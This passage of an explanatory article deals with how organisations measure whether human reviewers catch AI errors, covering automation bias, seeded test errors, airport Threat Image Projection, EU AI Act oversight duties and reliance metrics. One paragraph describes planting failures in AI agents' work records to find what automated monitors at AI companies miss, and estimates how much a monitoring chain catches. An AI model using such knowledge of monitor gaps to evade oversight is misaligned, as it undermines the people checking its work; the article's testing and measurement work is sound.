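| 4% | 60% | 16 |
| 2% | 60% | 8 |
| 2% | 20% | 16 |

In the last row, the better AI brings no benefit because the reviewer's decline offsets the improvement. A decline that steep may be unusual. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.1 per cent, no more than one error per 1,000 outputs could get through, even with no reviewer. But the organisation would still be paying for a check that catches little, and it might be relying on that check to stop one disastrous error.

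Some of the decline would be reasonable, because a vague doubt is weaker grounds for an override when errors are rare. The danger is that the reviewer stops looking for better evidence.

Office work could copy a remedy from airport security. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals. The software tells the screener at once whether they found the threat. An insurer could add two seeded errors to a reviewer's 40 daily claims. Even if the AI made only one error in 1,000 claims, the reviewer would see about one wrong claim in 20. The software has to remove the seeded errors before anyone acts on them, and the insurer has to count the time they take as part of the workload.

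A second reviewer is a more expensive remedy. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks an important decision after the first person, or in parallel without seeing the first person's answer. Two people who each catch 60 per cent of errors would together catch 84 per cent if their misses were unrelated. Their misses are probably related if the second person sees that a colleague has already approved the decision. A second crew member made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator, so an organisation that pays for two reviewers should at least keep their first judgements separate.

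### Making approval take some effort

On most screens, approval is the quickest way to clear an item because it takes one click, whereas an objection may require a written reason, a conversation with the manager and perhaps a replacement for the output. The EDPS notes that even the colours on a screen can make a reviewer more likely to accept a decision too quickly.

Asking reviewers for a reason when they approve, as well as when they override, makes the two choices take closer to the same effort. For serious decisions, the software could also leave out the "approve all" button. Rules like these would have stopped Cigna's doctors from signing 50 denials in ten seconds, as one of them said they did.

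The "healthy friction points" that Travis Rehl described to IT Brew slow the work down to bring in someone who knows the job. Friction without a clear purpose may do harm. If an AI agent uses identical boxes to ask permission to read a file, list a folder and delete a database, its user may get used to clicking "yes". The designer could let the agent read and list without asking, and make the box for deleting the database show what the deletion would destroy and whether anyone could restore it.

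A high approval rate may be a sign of too little friction, but it isn't proof. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. If VioGén were right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would also agree with it in 95 per cent of cases. To judge how well the officers reviewed its assessments, we would need to know whether the 5 per cent they didn't follow were the ones VioGén got wrong.

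### Letting reviewers see the evidence and object

According to the EDPS, Poland's job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but it was hard to use. They had too much work, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

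Targets can discourage proper review, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal policies and targets rewarded the number issued. According to the EDPS, these employees knew enough to override the system and in theory had the power to do so.

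A manager can look for similar problems by trying to do the reviewer's job for an hour, using only the reviewer's screen and permissions. The manager can check whether they can open the document needed to settle a doubtful case, and how holding an output until the next day would affect the queue and the reviewer's monthly figures. The manager can also ask when someone last stopped an output and how that person's superiors responded.

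In May 2026 the EDPS followed its report with a list of controls for EU institutions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* has something to offer for each cause of rubber-stamping:

| Cause | Controls on the checklist |
|---|---|
| Too many items | A maximum workload per shift, and no other tasks during oversight |
| Rare errors | Regular planted anomalies, and rotation between tasks |
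| Approval as the easy default | Override commands within easy reach, and analysis of all overrides |
| Missing evidence | A plain-language account of the reasoning, and decisions that staff can trace to their grounds |
| Penalty for delay or objection | Authority to halt the whole system without reprisal |

The list also includes "cool-down" periods after emotionally demanding decisions. The list is a tool for self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance, and an organisation could tick many boxes without improving anything. For example, it could tick the box for having a quota even if the quota were 3,000 claims per shift, so the organisation should write its capacity calculation next to that tick.

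### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between *providers*, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and *deployers*, who use it in their work. The Act's most detailed rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the Act from 27 July 2026.

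| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025, in milder form since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

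The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and the later one to AI in certain regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, these dates were postponed by 16 and 12 months respectively. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

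The original Article 4 required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The new version only requires them to take measures to support AI literacy, and explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The European Union says it made the change partly because of the burden on smaller companies. The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so deployers of high-risk systems will still have to appoint reviewers with the necessary competence and training.

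The European Commission's *Article 14*, as recently amended, requires a system's design to enable a reviewer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable the reviewer to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though law enforcement and border control can be exempt.

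The European Commission's *Article 26* lets deployers organise their own resources and activities when they implement the provider's oversight measures. It doesn't set a time per decision or a maximum workload. A reviewer with 36 seconds per case arguably lacks the "necessary support", but regulators and courts will have to decide what that phrase covers. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart doesn't show that the reviewer has the training, time or authority to object.

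The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and its Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can't avoid the rule by adding a token signature. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EDPS similarly says, as a practical point rather than a legal interpretation, that a process is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation after the AI amendments took effect.

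### Design, the person, or both

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act relies too much on the reviewer's own awareness. Article 14 imposes a design duty on providers, but for automation bias it requires only that the design enable reviewers to stay aware of the bias. A provider might try to meet this requirement with an on-screen warning. In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft simulator, most of the students who had only heard a warning still missed the aid's first silent failure.

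Legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier have criticised the Act for emphasising providers and awareness, arguing that it doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes of automation bias. A supporter of the Act could reply that Article 26(2) covers working context by requiring deployers to give reviewers authority and support, and that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective overall, so a warning alone can't be enough.

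The Act's text suggests that both the design and the person matter, but it divides the duties between two organisations that each control only part of the problem. The company that sells a claims tool can remove the "approve all" button but may not know that an insurer allows 20 seconds per claim, while the insurer can change the workload but can't redesign the tool. A purchase contract can partly solve this if the provider states how long a proper check takes and which errors to expect, and the insurer agrees to report if its reviewers can't keep up. Neither article places a duty directly on the reviewer, though employment contracts and professional rules may do so.

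### Whether a human reviewer can make matters worse

Requiring human review may do harm if it makes a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green argued this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). In his view, people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, justify the use of faulty algorithms, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

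The EDPS makes much the same argument. An organisation that expects people to catch a system's mistakes may test the system less thoroughly and put off improvements. When an error gets through, the organisation may blame the person who approved the output. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The letter refusing the vitamin D test carried a medical director's signature although, according to former employees, software had selected the claim for denial.

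The EDPS recommends investigating the whole arrangement after a failure. If a controller misses an important alert, for example, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures were good enough. This doesn't excuse a reviewer who had the time, evidence and authority to stop an error but didn't bother to look.

The main reply to Green is that the conditions for review can change. Practice helped students in the spacecraft simulator notice silent failures, and some bail judges did better than the algorithm they overrode. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions are therefore useful, because an organisation can check beforehand whether its reviewers meet them.

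Laux's more institutional reply, summarised by the EDPS, is "institutionalised distrust", meaning rules that assume reviewers and their employers may be biased or make mistakes. Organisations would have to justify using the system, publish tests of how well oversight works, and say whether it is real or only symbolic. Several people would share important decisions, overseers would serve limited terms with narrow mandates, and those affected could go to court. Laux accepts that this would not make AI systems free of risk. It would also be elaborate for checking a hotel's e-mails, so it fits public benefits and policing better.

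These replies address the claim that reviewers can't do the job, but not the objection that some systems shouldn't be used at all. Green would allow human oversight if a government agency had evidence that it worked and the public had approved the system beforehand. The EDPS also recommends that institutions review systems before launch, and says that no reviewer can make up for a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights. It adds in its checklist that a system that often needs human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its developers have fixed it.

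Suppose an AI gets 20 per cent of benefit decisions wrong, and the agency expects its reviewers to catch 70 per cent of those errors. If they do, 6 per cent of the final decisions will be wrong, assuming they introduce no errors of their own. If they catch only 25 per cent, 15 per cent of the final decisions will be wrong. An agency that would accept 6 per cent but not 15 needs evidence of its reviewers' catch rate before it launches the system.

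## Measuring whether review catches errors

The benefits agency can't get that evidence by counting how many outputs its reviewers approve. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and two reviewers, Clara and David, each check all 1,000. Each overrides 40 and approves 960.

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 40) | 30 | 4 |
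| Right outputs overridden (of 960) | 10 | 36 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 10% |
| Wrongful override rate | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 980 | 928 |

Without a reviewer, 960 outputs would have been right. With Clara's review 980 are right, and with David's 928. Overriding 40 outputs at random would have caught one or two errors, so David is only slightly better than chance. Yet a manager who sees that both reviewers override 4 per cent of outputs, the same as the AI's error rate, might conclude that both are doing well.

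### Separating skill from readiness to reject

The catch rate and the wrongful override rate tend to rise together, because a reviewer who becomes stricter catches more errors and also rejects more good work. Signal detection theory separates this strictness from skill. Gaube and colleagues describe AI monitoring in the same terms, with overseers gathering cues until they have enough evidence to intervene.

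The theory assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. For right outputs, the degrees of suspicion form a bell curve. For wrong outputs they form a second curve of the same shape, further up the scale. The reviewer overrides an output when suspicion passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

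**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful override rate)**

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Clara's d′ is 0.67 − (−2.31), or about 3.0. David's is −1.28 − (−1.78), or about 0.5.

A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a small study with a result close to this, in which ten experts judged fake reports about cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

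The measure helps a manager choose a remedy. If David kept the same d′ but became strict enough to catch 75 per cent of errors, he would also override about 57 per cent of the correct outputs, or nearly 550. Telling him to be more critical would therefore do more harm than good. He needs training or a different job. But Clara could raise her catch rate to 90 per cent by overriding about 42 correct outputs instead of ten.

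A skilled reviewer can also become too lenient. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute the poorer detection of rare threats to a change in how ready people are to respond. If Clara became so reluctant to override outputs that she overrode only one right output in 1,000, her catch rate would fall to about 46 per cent with her d′ unchanged. She would then need to lower her threshold for overriding rather than take a course to improve her d′.

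A reviewer's suspicion may not follow the two neat curves that d′ assumes, and d′ ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does, which determines where the threshold should be. It also has no finite value if someone catches every error or never overrides a right output. A common fix is to add half a case to each count and one to each total, so that ten catches out of ten become 10.5 out of 11. Researchers seldom use d′ for language models. Blanchard and colleagues list it for only one of the 18 studies they tabulate, a difficult quiz in which a chatbot mixed invented answers with correct ones.

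### How to seed errors

One way to find the errors that reviewers missed is to audit a sample of the cases in which they agreed with the AI, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. That is worth doing, but errors are sparse among approved outputs. In 100 of them, an auditor would expect to find about one error that Clara missed and about four that David missed, which is a lot of reading for a weak comparison. Seeded errors produce a result faster. A programme could work like this:

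1. *Choose realistic faults.* Start with mistakes the AI has actually made. The travel insurer could take a closed claim and have the AI's assessment confuse the booking date with the travel date. Ghanem recommends covering every kind of fault that matters, combining the AI's own errors with errors from an independent source, and adding comparable outputs without a fault. The faultless ones show how often the reviewer overrides good work.
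2. *Hide them.* Seeded outputs should look like all the others and arrive at unpredictable times. Reviewers should know that the programme exists, but not which items belong to it.
3. *Stop them before they take effect.* The software keeps a list that reviewers can't see and withdraws each seeded item after the decision, whatever it was. It also has to intercept escalations, or a lawyer may spend an afternoon on an invented clause.
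4. *Give feedback.* The reviewer learns at once whether they found the fault and, if not, which document would have revealed it.
5. *Record results by type of fault.* A reviewer who catches 28 of 30 wrong figures but only two of ten omissions has an overall catch rate of 75 per cent, which conceals a serious weakness.

Seeded errors cover only faults that somebody thought of, and they may be easier to find than real ones. An organisation can check results from seeded errors against real errors that come to light later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies take randomly selected outputs and record what kind of human review each received, how much AI helped with that review, which defects emerged, how severe they were and how long they took to surface.

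If reviewers catch 80 per cent of seeded errors and the AI gets 40 of 1,000 outputs wrong, they should miss about eight of the 40. If a thorough later audit finds that they missed 20, the seeded errors were probably easier to catch than the real ones.

### What airports have learned

Airports measure screeners this way with Threat Image Projection (TIP), software that inserts fictional threats into luggage X-rays. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who finds too few of these threats must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a similar arrangement in the United States, where managers review the results every month and the required score is secret.

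Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of the inserted threats. They then asked 51 screeners from that airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34 per cent to be unrealistic, after the researchers corrected for how they had picked the images. The figure was 65 per cent for images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent for those with a bag or suitcase. In some images an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it.

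Riz à Porta and colleagues think the score probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find, since unrealistic threats should be easier to spot. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on inserted images also do better in a separate certification test. An insurer should likewise treat an 88 per cent catch rate on seeded claims as an optimistic estimate, and put more trust in the difference between two reviewers' rates, provided both reviewed enough seeded claims.

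It is less certain whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that it should, but their study measured realism, not whether screeners improved. Real bombs are too rare for anyone to measure improvement by counting the ones screeners catch.

Threat Image Projection (TIP), which inserts fake threats into X-ray images, tests only the person at the screen. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) therefore also ran roughly 6,500 tests a year in which role players tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Covert tests by an outside inspector led the TSA to retrain its screeners nationwide in 2015. Test results can also be collected incompletely. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that airports submit complete TIP results to the national database and that the TSA analyse them for ways to improve performance.

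AI companies have started to test their automatic monitors in this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research planted failures in records of real AI agents' work to see what monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. There is no known public test of the people who review what such monitors flag, according to the paper, which proposes measuring the whole chain. If monitoring covers 90 per cent of the activity, the monitor flags 80 per cent of the problems it covers and reviewers recognise 70 per cent of those, the chain catches only about half of all problems.

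### How many seeded errors are enough

A reviewer who catches eight of ten seeded errors has a catch rate of 80 per cent, but the true rate could be very different. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works for small samples, gives the plausible range:

**(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)**

Here *p* is the share caught and *n* is the number of seeded errors.

| Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
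|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

A reviewer who gets two seeded errors a day sees ten in a week and needs five weeks to reach 50. A weekly ranking would mostly reflect luck, because even among reviewers who all catch 80 per cent in the long run, about one in eight would find six or fewer of the ten in a given week. The insurer can pool a week's results to judge the whole team, but should wait several weeks before judging one person.

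### Indicators that are easier to collect

Seeding takes work, so managers also look for signs in the data they already have. Ghanem lists indicators for seven conditions of effective review. Each can reveal a problem, and each can mislead:

| Indicator | Problem it can reveal | How people can game or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded errors without AI | The reviewer lacks subject knowledge | A good score doesn't rule out deference once the AI's answer is visible |
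| Typical review time and length of the queue | Reviews are too short to be real | A reviewer can leave a case open during a coffee break; a fast expert looks careless |
| Missing fields in decision records | The reviewer lacked evidence | Stock phrases fill every field |
| Share of decisions with a judgement recorded first, and how often it differs from the AI's | The reviewer starts from the AI's answer | The reviewer types "approve" every time, or looks at the AI's answer elsewhere |
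| Catch rate on seeded errors over time | Attention is fading | Colleagues warn each other, or learn to spot the fakes |
| Override rate compared with the AI's error rate | The reviewer approves everything | The rates match, but the reviewer overrides the wrong cases |
| Reporting lines and conflicts of interest | The reviewer answers to the team that built the AI | The chart is correct, but the pressure is informal |
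| Time to stop the system in a drill | The stop procedure doesn't work | Everybody knew the date of the drill |

Extreme review times are the easiest to interpret. Nobody can study a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, the average at Cigna. A typical time of four minutes is much less informative, and the manager should check whether difficult cases take longer than simple ones. Blanchard and colleagues consider satisfaction and reported confidence poor substitutes for measuring reliance. They regard recorded behaviour, such as whether someone consulted a source or revised an answer, as more direct evidence. The insurer could log whether Ben opened the policy certificate. He needs to open it to review many claims, but doing so doesn't prove that he understood it.

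Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". This standard is too strict over short periods or for very accurate systems. If 4 per cent of outputs are wrong, the chance that 100 outputs contain no error is under 2 per cent, so 100 approvals in a row are suspicious. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, 200 outputs will contain no error about 82 per cent of the time, and approving all of them is usually right.

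Turning the comparison into a quota would be worse. If the insurer required everyone to override 4 per cent of claims because the AI is wrong that often, David would already meet the target. If a new version of the AI got only 1 per cent wrong, even a perfect reviewer would have to override 30 correct outputs per 1,000 to reach 40, which would cost $3,000 at $100 each. In a month with 80 errors, a reviewer might stop looking after finding 40. The quota would also make the comparison useless as an indicator, because the override rate would show only that reviewers were following the rule.

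A manager who collects these indicators should therefore use them to choose which cases to read, not to set targets or anyone's pay.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* adds reports of near misses and a later check of whether reviewers could change the outcome. For example, the manager could look up the last 20 times a reviewer overrode the AI. If a supervisor quietly reversed 15 of those decisions, the reviewers may be catching errors that still reach customers.

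### Measuring when people change their minds

A catch rate shows that a reviewer accepted a wrong output, but not whether the AI talked them out of a right answer or they never knew it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by recording the person's answer before and after they see the AI's. Their two measures are:

- *Relative AI reliance (RAIR):* of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person ends up right.
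- *Relative self-reliance (RSR):* of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stays right.

Suppose Ben decides whether to pay or refuse 100 claims, then sees the AI's answers and decides again:

| Ben's first answer | AI's answer | Claims | Ben right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
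| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Ben's RAIR is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent, and his RSR is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent. Both measures leave out the 70 claims on which he and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose answer he was relying on. His catch rate, which includes the five claims they both got wrong, is 4 out of 15, or 27 per cent. To catch those five, he needs to know more about insurance, because keeping his first answer would not have helped.

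RAIR and RSR only make sense together. When Ben and the AI disagree, he switches to its answer 60 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong, so he isn't telling good advice from bad. His RAIR is 60 per cent and his RSR is 40 per cent. Whenever the two add up to 100 per cent, the person is switching equally often when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment comes close to this pattern. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw which words had influenced it.

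| | RAIR | RSR | Correct before AI | Correct after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without the highlighted words, people switched to the AI's answer in about 30 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues read the corresponding RSR of 71.9 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similarity of the two rates suggests that people were mostly just reluctant to switch. With the highlighted words, the rates were 39 and 31 per cent, a modest sign of better judgement, though the rise in RAIR from 30 to 39 per cent was only just statistically significant.

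Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Neither group clearly achieved that. Ben doesn't either, because he gets 81 answers right and the AI alone gets 85. He would reach 86 if he kept nine of the ten right answers that the AI disputed.

Other experiments show that a gain on one measure can hide a loss, or no clear change, on the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed important features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference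 that could be due to chance. Someone who saw only the combined score might have adopted the explanations to catch more errors.

The main drawback for an insurer is that these measures need many cases. Ben's RSR is based on ten of the 100 claims, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 17 to 69 per cent. The insurer could narrow that interval much faster by using old claims that the AI is known to have got wrong than by waiting for new ones.

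### Testing compliance with the law

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, so organisations need a way to prove that theirs is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches.

An auditor with a checklist can establish that a stop button exists, that the reviewer has attended training and that someone has told them about automation bias. These checks are easy, and a missing stop button is worth finding. But one of the sample items is whether the training was adequate for understanding the system's limits, which a certificate can't show. Auditors can also keep adding items without end, such as skills and shift lengths.

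In an empirical test, reviewers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Researchers can also compare two screen designs or ways of organising the work. Such tests need people who know how to run experiments, and a result from hiring may not apply to credit scoring. Nobody has settled when to repeat them, for instance whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements also lack an agreed right answer, which makes errors harder to plant in the test outputs. A wrong date is easy to plant, but an unfair decision is harder if experts disagree about what is fair.

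Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an experiment, perhaps by adding the experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss an organisation that passes the checklist even though its reviewers catch only one error in ten. Where a missed error could cost someone their income or health, the assessment should include a test with seeded errors from the start.

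Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend any choice as the best possible one. Small companies would face the most uncertainty. When the paper appeared, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and the international bodies ISO and IEC were working on standards. Langer and colleagues want psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers to contribute.

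It would be sensible for the standards bodies to define how to run and report a test, and for regulators to set the minimum result for each use based on how much harm a missed error would do. The organisation would then test its own reviewers under its normal workload, with an outside auditor checking the seeded errors. The organisation should not choose its own pass mark after seeing the score.

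The benefits agency's reviewers need to catch at least 70 per cent of errors to keep wrong decisions to 6 per cent. If they catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the confidence interval for their catch rate starts at 67 per cent, so up to 6.6 per cent of final decisions could still be wrong. If they catch 160 of 200, the interval starts at 74 per cent, and up to about 5.2 per cent could be wrong. The agency would then have reasonable evidence that it meets its limit, as long as the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones and the reviewers add few errors of their own.
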